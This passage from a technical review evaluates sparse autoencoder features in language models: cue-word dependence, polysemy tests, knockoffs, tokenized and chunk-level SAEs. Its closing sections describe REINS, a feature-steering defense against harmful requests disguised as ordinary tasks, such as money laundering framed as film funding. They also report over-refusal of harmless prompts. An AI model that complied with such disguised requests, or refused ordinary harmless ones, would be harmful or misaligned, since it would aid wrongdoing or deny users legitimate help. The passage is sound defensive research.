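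One set, s1K-1.1, has hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning. The other has questions on many subjects, also with written reasoning. For comparison, the researchers took ordinary web text from a collection called the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation:

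$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The top 100 features became the candidates. In the main configurations their average *d* ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which by convention is a medium to large difference, but activations on reasoning and ordinary text still overlapped a lot. In one configuration with an average *d* of 0.83, a randomly chosen reasoning text activated a feature more strongly than a randomly chosen ordinary text only about 67% of the time.

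The two sets of reasoning texts also produced quite different candidate features. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both, so most of the candidates were probably responding to something more specific.

### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts. They then inserted some of these into ordinary texts in eight ways. Four used three single tokens, placed at the start, spread through the text, put in place of random words, or written as a comma-separated list. The others used two pairs, one triple, or tokens with the words that usually come before them.

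They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, recalculated Cohen's *d*, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect. The last column shows how the shares varied across the fourteen main configurations.

| Class | Cohen's *d* | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
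| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure, that a few tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates, is the total for the first three classes. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but it holds only for the main 14. The range across all 22 is 43% to 96%.

The three classes differ greatly in strictness. If activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that an altered text activates the feature more strongly than an unaltered one 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. At a *d* of 0.8, it would do so 71% of the time. Across the main fourteen configurations combined, 74% of candidates fall into one of the three classes, but only 44% fall into the strictest. In two Gemma 2 models, the strictest class contains 1% to 8% of candidates.

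Taking the best of eight methods could inflate the results, but probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2, even in eight tries.

A more serious problem is the position of the inserted tokens. In the one configuration where the researchers compared insertion methods, putting tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for about 70% of the features. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at those tokens can't depend on the ordinary text that follows. The result shows that the tokens can activate the feature when nothing comes before them, but not that the feature would still fire after a context that makes reasoning unlikely. Spreading the tokens through the text tests that better.

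In the same configuration, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so a typical feature still activated less with inserted tokens than on reasoning text. A few very strong features probably dominate the average.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a concept like coffee. If someone inserts "coffee" into a text about taxes, the text now mentions coffee, so a good coffee feature should fire. The test would need a token that doesn't express the concept, such as "coff" in "coffin". Inserting tokens also can't show whether a feature fails to fire when other words express the concept.

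### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, 248 in all, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini each feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and it proposed what the feature might be detecting. In each round, Gemini wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted this hypothesis and five paraphrases that kept the content of reasoning texts but changed the wording.

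The thresholds were set relative to the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above 50% of that maximum, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5%. For a feature with a maximum of 200, the limits would be 100 and 10. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature represented reasoning.

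None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models failed too. One feature had fired on plans such as "First, I need to examine the steps", but it also fired on directions to a ruined temple. Another fired on instructions for packing china, apparently because they contained the words "separately" and "individually". A third fired on an account of someone stocking an office break room.

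The counterexamples had to be strong. A spurious activation at 30% of a feature's maximum wouldn't have counted, nor would a paraphrase that only halved the activation. Still, they don't seem to have been hard to find. The paper gives the number of search rounds for only 153 of the 248 features and doesn't explain why. For 115 of those 153, the search ended within two rounds, which means at least three of the ten texts of each kind had succeeded.

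Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a reasoning feature is strict. A feature could fail this test and still activate correctly on most ordinary text, because Gemini wrote its counterexamples to break the feature. The search shows that counterexamples exist but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary text.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Planning how to pack china one step at a time is arguably a simple form of reasoning. One paraphrase may have the opposite problem. In the original text, a narrator works out that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase just states the method and the result. The arithmetic is the same, but much of the working out is gone, so a feature for deliberation might reasonably not activate. The paper doesn't report having people check whether the paraphrases keep the reasoning.

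Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts. Three of the 153 features were counted as failures although the search had reached its limit of ten rounds. If the researchers had also run a known good feature through the search as a control, such as one for Arabic script, readers could tell whether any feature can pass. The result is good evidence that these features respond strongly to phrasing, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to do with reasoning.

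A small steering experiment adds little evidence. The researchers raised each of the top three features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B by twice its maximum. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's output. Installation and removal tests address whether the model uses a feature in normal operation.

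Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones. They accept that some features may mix a cue with part of the reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features or represented in a way no single feature can capture.

### One word with several meanings

Ambiguous words allow a test to change the concept while keeping the spelling fixed. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called PS-Eval, built from 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which is a single token in GPT-2 Small. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "space" does in an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth. In the other half, the meanings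 differ, as when one of the sentences is about astronauts in outer space.

For each sentence, the researchers found the feature that fires most strongly on the word. A good SAE should have the same strongest feature when the meaning is the same and a different one when it changes. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same strongest feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different strongest features. (Here "specificity" has its medical sense.)

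Neither number is informative without the other. An SAE with random activations reached the highest possible specificity because its strongest feature almost never repeats. SAEs trained on attention-layer output had a milder version of this problem. They separated different meanings more often than SAEs trained on the residual stream did, but had a lower combined score for precision and recall.

Specificity improved from about the sixth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers onward, which fits the idea that context gradually modifies a token's starting vector. JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs had lower combined scores than plain ReLU ones, so an activation rule designed for better reconstruction with fewer features doesn't necessarily separate meanings better. However, Minegishi and colleagues by default trained their SAEs on sentences from the test dataset, so the ranking may differ for public SAEs trained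 on general text.

The test can reveal a feature that responds to a word in any sense if it is the strongest feature on that word, but it can also miss such a feature. The researchers calculated which next tokens the strongest features promote. For "ball" meaning a formal dance, the top seven include "oons", "istics", "antine", "park" and "asted". The researchers take "park" as a sign of the social meaning, but the feature seems more likely to complete words that begin with "ball", such as "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The sporting sense has a different strongest feature, so the test counts the pair as a success.

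PS-Eval can also make the opposite error. Suppose "space" always activates a string detector at 8, and also activates an astronomy feature or a gap feature at 5, depending on the sentence. Both concept features work perfectly, but PS-Eval records a failure because it compares only the strongest feature, which is the string detector in both sentences. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest comparing all the active features. The test also has no look-alike words, so it can't detect a coffee feature that fires on "coffin".

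### New texts similar to the old ones

Tian and colleagues test whether a feature misses instances of its concept. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short excerpts that activate it and had the model write ten imitations. The feature's sensitivity is the share of imitations that activate it. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 with very good label scores, 23 activated on two or fewer of the ten imitations.

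Human raters found 79% of 62 failed imitations indistinguishable from the feature's own excerpts, close to the 83% for real excerpts. But a single feature's score is imprecise. If the feature fires on five of ten texts, its true firing rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope collection, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in a second collection, which covers seven types of SAE. A large SAE may well have more precise features that each cover less of their concept, as we would expect from feature splitting and absorption.

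This test can't reliably identify a feature that responds only to a particular string. In the paper's illustration, a feature fires on texts about watermelons, and the new texts all contain the word "watermelon", so a feature that responded only to that word would get a perfect score. The paraphrases in the counterexample search have a similar purpose, but Gemini wrote them under the opposite instruction, to avoid the original wording. A feature that fires on this test's texts but not on the paraphrases probably depends on the words.

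Tian and colleagues also kept only features that fired at least fifteen times in the sample and still fired on at least 90% of their own excerpts when those excerpts were shortened. In their main SAE, this left 2,061 of 10,000 features. The excluded features include rare ones and ones that need a long context, and either kind could be more or less sensitive than the features tested.

### Overlap between activation distributions

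A feature can fire on two concepts and still tell them apart by strength. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure this with a separability score. They take texts or words in *k* classes, such as the four topics of a news dataset, and record the distribution *p*ᵢ of a feature's activations for each class. With $\bar{p}$ as the average of these distributions and *H* as entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

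$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose a coffee feature fires at 10 on three-quarters of the uses of "coffee" and at 2 on the rest, and always at 2 on "coffin". The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.954 bits, and their separate entropies average 0.406 bits. The score is the square root of the difference, √0.548, or 0.74.

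Fereidouni and colleagues compared the neurons of Gemma 2 2B with the features of two SAEs, using the average score over all neurons or features.

| Classes | Model's neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Kinds of named entity (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
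| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

Some of the SAEs' advantage may come from how the score treats rare firing. A feature that fires for only one class automatically scores 1, so a feature that fires just once in the whole dataset scores 1 whatever it represents. SAE features fire far less often than neurons. Suppressing one concept affected the others less where separability was higher (a correlation of 0.77 for methods that suppress activations only partly), which gives the score some independent support.

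Broad classes such as news categories don't test for misfires on similar words. A feature for the letters "coff" might fire mainly in one category and look well separated. The same formula would be more useful with "coffee" and "coffin" as the two classes. A string detector that fires equally on both words would score 0. If the feature fired on both but always more weakly on the wrong word, it would score 1. A feature can therefore score high and still misfire often, as long as its misfires differ in strength from its correct firings. When the misfires are weaker, a threshold on activation strength would also work.

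### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Anyone who compares thousands of features with a label will find some that match it by chance. If 512 useless features each have a 5% chance of seeming relevant, about 26 will. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs to limit such errors. The method compares every feature with a fake one known to be useless.

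The fake, or knockoff, has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but the program generates it without looking at the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from originals and knockoffs together. For feature *j*, the statistic *W*ⱼ is the size of the original's weight minus the size of the knockoff's weight. If the feature carries no information of its own about the label, *W*ⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with *W*ⱼ at or above the smallest threshold *t* for which

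$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here # means "the number of", and *q* is the share of false discoveries that the user will accept on average. Enkhbayar set *q* to 0.1 and applied the method to 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews. The test covered the 512 features with the highest average activation in one layer of Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 features, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had a statistic of −0.158 or lower.

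The true error rate could exceed the 10% limit because the knockoffs don't closely resemble the original SAE activations. The knockoffs come from a normal distribution, so they can be negative and are almost never exactly zero, while SAE activations are never negative and are often zero.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but this doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. It can miss two useful features when each makes the other redundant.

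Knockoffs also can't separate a concept from its cue words. A feature that responds only to the letters of "terrible" helps predict negative reviews, so the method would correctly select it. Ma and colleagues applied a stricter correction for multiple testing when they chose their candidates, and many of the candidates still responded to a few inserted tokens. Knockoffs would be more informative on texts where the cue word is equally common with and without the concept, because a detector for that word would then not help predict the label.

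### The tests compared

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of sentences | Concept without word, word without concept, look-alikes | Activation in each set | String detectors, leaks, missed concepts | How common misfires are in ordinary text |
| Token injection | Ordinary text with a feature's strongest tokens added | Size of the rise in activation | Dependence on cue words for abstract behaviours | Missed concepts; string detectors for plain nouns |
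| Counterexample search | Texts written to break a hypothesis | False positives and false negatives | Dependence on phrasing; wrong labels | Error rates in normal use |
| Ambiguous words | Pairs of sentences with one word in common | Whether the strongest feature changes | Features for a word in any sense | Look-alikes; faults in weaker features |
| Similar new texts | Imitations of a feature's excerpts | Share that activates the feature | Missed concepts | Misfires; string detectors |
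| Distribution overlap | Texts or words sorted into classes | Separability from 0 to 1 | Whether strength distinguishes the classes | Misfires on words outside the classes |
| Knockoffs | Activations and labels for many texts | A list of selected features | Chance matches with the label | Whether a feature follows the concept or its cue |

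## Correcting the features and the way they are used

When a feature fires on the wrong word, the remedy depends on whether the label is wrong, the feature leaks, or the feature detects a string. Researchers can also keep the same features and change how they read or steer with them.

### Rewriting a label

Relabelling a feature requires evidence that could contradict the old label. The examples given to the labelling model should cover both weak and strong activations, as well as similar-looking words, including those that do not activate the feature.

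Suppose a feature fires at 10 on "coffeeshop" and "coffin" and does not fire on "espresso" or "table". In a test with ten sentences for each word, the label "references to coffee" predicts firing on "coffeeshop" and "espresso", so its correlation with the real activations is zero. The label "words that begin with 'coff'" has a correlation of 1. The word "coffin" is rare in ordinary text, so the incorrect coffee label could have a much higher correlation there.

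The instructions given to the labelling model also affect the labels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, asked for a pattern shared by whole 128-token passages and told the model not to search for a trigger token. A model following these instructions would not write "words that begin with 'coff'", even if every passage contained the word "coffin". The instructions suit features that represent whole passages, but they would hide the fact that a feature detects a string of letters.

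A label can also draw on the feature's effect on the output, such as the tokens its decoder direction promotes, but this can mislead too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose strongest firings and promoted tokens both suggest "Tuesday". But it also fires on the other days of the week, including "Friday", when the token doesn't begin with a space. Each day has its own feature, and this one fires together with the day's feature to mark the missing space. Under the label "Tuesday", its firings on "Friday" would count as misfires. Its role became clear only when Clarke and colleagues examined which features fire together.

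Better sampling of excerpts may be enough in simple cases, since o4-mini labelled one feature "coffee and coffins" for Ronge and colleagues. But Paulo and colleagues compared sampling methods on general text, so their results don't show how often relabelling would catch a look-alike word.

### What a higher threshold costs

A threshold removes weak misfires, but it also removes correct firings that are equally weak. In a made-up example, a coffee feature should fire on 100 tokens. It fires with an activation of 5 on 60 of them ("coffee"), 2 on 25 ("espresso") and 1 on 10 ("barista"), and doesn't fire on the other five. It also misfires with an activation of 1 on 20 instances of "coffin" and 0.3 on 30 instances of "tea".

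| Threshold | Correct firings | Misfires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 50 | 66% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 20 | 83% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 85 | 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

Silencing "tea" has no downside here, but silencing "coffin" also silences "barista". A threshold of 3 silences "espresso" too, without further improving precision.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, recommend setting a minimum activation when evaluating features. They reason that a weak activation usually means the input has little similarity to the encoder direction. They don't measure how many correct firings this threshold would remove.

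Some weak firings carry information even when they don't fit the feature's label. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found one feature for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on "many of" and "almost all of", but the "some of" feature is stronger on "many of" and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost all of". A threshold that removed the weaker firing would make "many of" look the same as "some of".

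The texts used to set a threshold also matter. Wang and colleagues set each feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. If a look-alike word appears in one document in 500, there is about a 66% chance that none of the 208 contains it. It would be safer to set the threshold using sentences with look-alike words, then measure recall on sentences that express the concept in varied wording. None of these researchers checked their thresholds against look-alike words.

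### Tokenized SAEs

No threshold can repair a feature that fires as strongly on "coffin" as on "coffee". Dooms and Wilhelm try to remove the reason SAEs learn such features. Some short token sequences are over a million times as common in training text as an arbitrary sequence, so an SAE greatly lowers its loss by reconstructing them well.

They estimate that 35% to 45% of features in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They also describe the first 21 features of one layer by hand. Nine of these respond to a single token, such as "Pier", "told" or the fragment "Ste".

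This is far above the 0.12% that Cho and colleagues counted in the same model, probably because the definitions differ. Cho and colleagues required a feature's highest activation to exceed the second highest by 30%, which excludes a feature that fires about equally on every occurrence of its word. Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model one token at a time and looked at which features fired. Their method could overestimate the number of string detectors, because a good coffee feature should also fire on "coffee" by itself.

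A tokenized SAE has a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers run the model on each token by itself, after the marker that starts a text. They store the resulting activation vector in the table, at half its size.
2. The encoder computes the feature activations from the residual stream as usual.
3. The decoder adds up the active features' directions, then adds the table's vector for the current token.
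4. Training adjusts the table along with the rest of the SAE. The table has a higher learning rate because each entry changes only when its token occurs.

For token *t*, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{u}_t$$

where **u**ₜ is the vector from the table. Suppose the fragment "coff" by itself produces 5**s**, where **s** is its spelling, and 5**s** + 5**f** in a sentence about a funeral. An ordinary SAE has to supply both parts from its features. If the table supplies 5**s**, the features need only supply 5**f**, and a "coff" feature would add the spelling twice. Training therefore no longer rewards it.

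The encoder still reads the whole vector, including the spelling, so a concept feature can still fire on a similar-looking word. The table could also supply more than spelling. If "coffee" is a single token, its vector already represents the drink as well as the spelling, and the table could supply both. The SAE would then be unlikely to learn a feature that fires on "coffee", which would replace a false positive with a false negative. Dooms and Wilhelm leave a closer study of the table's contents for later work.

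In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, their SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the features fired strongly on any single token. Running Pythia 1.4B on an SAE's reconstruction makes it worse at predicting text. With their SAEs, the increase in prediction error was 41% smaller than with ordinary ones in layer 12, 32% smaller in layer 16 and 22% smaller in layer 20. They trained these SAEs only briefly.

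The researchers also scored 20 features from each of five SAEs, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Adding the table raised the average score from 1.1 to 2.9 for one type of SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another. But the public SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so much of the improvement may reflect weak baselines.

Tokenized SAEs can still contain string detectors. Dooms and Wilhelm describe four of the first 25 features in one such SAE as responding to part of a word. The table covers only what can be predicted from the current token alone, so an SAE can still benefit from learning pairs such as "coff" followed by "in". They tested the method on general text, not on look-alike words.

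### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang and colleagues use a chunk-level SAE, which takes as input the average vector over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of the vector at one token. If "coffin" adds 5 along the direction for its spelling at one token out of 128, it contributes only 0.04 to the average. A topic that adds 1 along its own direction at 64 of the tokens contributes 0.5. Averaging therefore favours topics over isolated words, although a word that recurs throughout the passage will still contribute to the average.

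They trained three versions:

- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs the average vector it receives.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average vector of a neighbouring passage in the same document.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both.

For neighbouring passages A and B, with averages **μ**_A and **μ**_B, Cross-Chunk's main loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_B\|^2+\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|^2\Big)$$

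where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the SAE's prediction. The language model processes the passages separately, so neither average contains information from the other passage. Features that capture a common subject should reduce this loss more than features for wording found in only one passage.

All the SAEs used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the same billion tokens of text, with 65,536 features each. For comparison, the researchers trained two token-level SAEs. One, BatchTopK, activates an average of 128 features per token. The other, Temporal, is also trained to activate similar features on neighbouring tokens.

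They then randomly sampled 1,000 features from each SAE. A language model classified the best explanation for each feature as a concept, a surface pattern or neither, based on ten texts that strongly activate the feature. An explanation counted as a concept only if it covered at least six of the texts and no rule about words, phrases, names or formatting could account for the pattern.

By this standard, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represent concepts, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for Temporal. With 1,000 features, the 95% intervals are about 32% to 38% for Mean-Chunk and 15% to 20% for BatchTopK. The other 82.8% of BatchTopK features aren't all string detectors, because a feature also failed if the judge found no common pattern. The census used only strong activations, so a concept feature with weak spurious activations would pass.

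Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages with different wording. The task was to take one passage and find another from the same document among 749 candidates, where the two shared at most 10% of their vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal.

### A cue-word test for chunk-level features

Wang and colleagues also tested five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). For each kind, they chose one feature per SAE and fixed its cutoff. They then had a language model rewrite held-out passages to produce cue-free versions, which kept the reasoning without words such as "wait", and cue-only versions, which kept such words without the reasoning.

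The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the two token-level features each detected under 5%. The researchers also computed a score across all five kinds of reasoning by averaging the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A feature that never fires would score 50%.

BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, which means that Temporal's features fired on cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones. Joint-Chunk scored 59.2% to 64.0% in three settings, so its features fired on cue-free passages 18 to 28 points more often than on cue-only ones. Some dependence on cue words may therefore remain.

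The test was harder for the token-level SAEs because the cue-only passages included the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, while nobody selected words that had activated the chunk-level features. Part of the difference may also come from averaging after training. When the researchers averaged the BatchTopK activations over 128-token passages, the share of cue-only passages that the backtracking feature ignored rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected fell by 31 points.

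This is closer to a test of misfires than the general benchmarks are, because it includes cue words in the wrong context, but it doesn't include look-alikes such as "coffin". A chunk-level feature can't show which token activated it, and averaging dilutes a single mention of coffee as much as a single mention of a coffin, so it is a poor replacement for a feature that has to detect one word.

### Nested dictionaries and absorption

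When a narrow feature absorbs part of a broader one, the broad feature stops firing on some examples of its concept. Matryoshka SAEs address this by dividing the features into nested groups, from a small subset to the full set, and requiring each group to reconstruct the activation by itself.

Suppose the vector for "tea" is **h** + **t**, where **h** stands for hot drinks, **t** stands for what is particular to tea, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. If the smallest group has a hot-drinks feature but no tea feature, its squared error on "tea" is 2 when the hot-drinks feature is silent and 1 when it fires with strength 1. Firing on "tea" therefore lowers that group's loss, and a tea feature in a larger group needs to add only **t**.

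Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the SAE's architecture. Each broad feature has 16 or 64 narrow ones, which can fire only when the broad one does. A tea feature therefore can't fire in place of the hot-drinks feature above it. On Gemma 2 2B, this design had less absorption than an ordinary SAE, and absorption grew more slowly as the SAE got larger. This is indirect evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed for the same purpose but rely on the training objective alone.

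The absorption test measures how well a single feature identifies words that begin with a given letter. A better result therefore means that a spelling feature misses fewer of the words it should detect. It suggests that broad features in general may also miss fewer cases, but it doesn't show that concept features misfire less.

A comparison across languages is more relevant to whether features represent concepts. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. The average difference, on a scale from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no features in common), was 5.7 to 9.4 for the hierarchical SAE and 7.2 to 10.9 for the ordinary one, depending on the language pair.

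The hierarchical SAE still has features for spelling and sound. In a text about the creator of the Smurfs, it used a broad feature for words that sound like "pay" and a narrow one for the token "Pey". It also used a feature for comic books, while the ordinary SAE had no such feature among its 32 strongest. Muchane and colleagues didn't test look-alike words, and a hierarchy could just as easily organise string detectors as remove them.

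### Reading several features together

When only imperfect features are available, a user could require two of them to fire together. A rule that reports coffee only when a coffee feature and a drinks feature both fire would not report it for "coffin" unless the drinks feature also fired. Requiring both features lowers recall. If each feature fires on 90% of coffee mentions and their misses are independent, both fire on 81%.

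Clarke and colleagues looked for groups of related features. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires. They linked the pairs with high ratios and examined the resulting clusters.

One cluster in GPT-2 Small contains five features that fire mostly on "how". Different features are strongest when the word asks a question, describes a manner or expresses a degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", so the group shows which sense the word has. An ambiguous phrase such as "how I train you" activates several at once. This evidence is qualitative, since the researchers searched for clusters they could interpret and didn't measure how often the readings were right. The clusters also became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs.

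The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in the residual stream from labelled examples. Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to detect number words from "one" to "ten" and compared it with a cluster of features that covered only "two" to "ten". A detector built from that cluster would have missed "one", which had a separate feature. That feature rarely fired with those in the cluster, although it lay closer to the probe's direction than they did.

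A probe can also use everything in the residual stream, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Several SAE features together could still do better than a probe if their sparsity made a concept easier to learn from few examples. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features to sort scientific papers into eight fields, and the Cross-Chunk SAE reached 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years. But the study compared SAEs with one another, so it doesn't show an advantage over a probe.

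Che and Li's results favour the direct approach, at least over single features, because removing the known–unknown direction changed abstention in Gemma far more than removing either of the best single features did. On present evidence, the better argument for features is that a person can inspect each one and leave out those that misfire, whereas a probe has no separate parts to inspect. A probe can also learn a word's spelling instead of the concept if its training examples never separate the two, so it needs look-alike negatives as much as a labelling model does.

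### Choosing steering features by their effect

A label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, but steering depends on what the feature's decoder direction does to the output. A feature can respond reliably to a concept without making the model produce it. Steering therefore requires selecting the right features, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025).

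Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, choose some of their steering features by effect. Their method is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests that someone has disguised as ordinary tasks. It first lets the model begin an unsteered answer, which the user never sees, and takes its key words from at most the first 32 tokens. It then estimates how much each feature supports those words:

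$$\text{support}_i = \sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the chosen words and *t* runs over token positions. If a feature's activation is 4 at one position, and one more unit of activation there would raise log *p* by 0.5, that position contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is an estimate for small changes, and it can be wrong about the effect of reducing the feature to zero.

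In Qwen3.5-4B-Base, REINS sets the 12 features with the highest adjusted scores to zero throughout the new answer. For the first eight tokens, it also raises two refusal features, chosen because they were more active in sample refusals than in neutral or harmful answers.

When a request for help with money laundering was disguised as a question about film funding, REINS suppressed features that usually activate on texts about buying drugs and looking up private addresses. A search for features labelled "money laundering" would have missed them. Ding and colleagues think these features represent support for harmful tasks in general, but someone who relied on the narrower labels would call their activation here spurious. REINS still relies partly on descriptions, because it lowers the scores of features whose typical texts involve refusals or formatting.

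Ding and colleagues made 900 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. They held back 300 pairs for the results below. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench is a test graded on free-text answers.

| Measure | Unsteered | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received harmful answers | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Harmful requests refused | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
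| Matched harmless requests refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

Like earlier refusal steering, REINS without the gate refused more harmless requests (67 of 300, up from 11 with the gate) and gave much worse free-text answers. Ding and colleagues also compared REINS with a method based on the work of O'Brien and colleagues, which gave harmful answers to 65.0% of the harmful requests. The result is weak evidence about the original method, because Ding and colleagues' version suppresses features, whereas O'Brien and colleagues raised a refusal feature.

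### Steering only when the prompt meets a condition

The gate decides from the prompt whether to steer at all. It averages each feature's activation over the prompt's tokens to form a vector **v**. The researchers computed the same averages for harmful and harmless calibration prompts, subtracted one set from the other, and kept the 256 largest differences as a vector **w**. The gate opens if

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) \ge \tau$$

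The threshold τ was chosen to open the gate for as many harmful calibration prompts as possible while opening it for no more than 10% of the harmless ones. In the final test, the gate opened for 99.3% of the harmful requests and 4.3% of the matched harmless ones. With gated steering, the model refused 14 of the 300 harmless requests, only three more than without steering.

The gate reduces over-refusal by leaving almost all harmless prompts unsteered, but it does not make the steering itself more precise. A harmless prompt that opens the gate receives the full intervention, whereas scaling a feature changes only the tokens where that feature already fires.

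The result also depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. In the published pair about film funding, the harmful request mentions "gray-market cash" and "untraceable" payments, while the harmless one asks how filmmakers "legitimately" build support. The gate could separate the two by the alarming words in the first, without detecting what the user wants.

Ding and colleagues measured over-refusal on these matched requests, which aren't designed to contain misleading words. A question about killing a Python process would be a harder test. A single misfire matters more in a short question, because if a violence feature misfired only on "kill", its average would be a tenth of that activation over ten tokens but a hundredth over 100. Running the gate on XSTest's harmless prompts would show how often such misfires open it.
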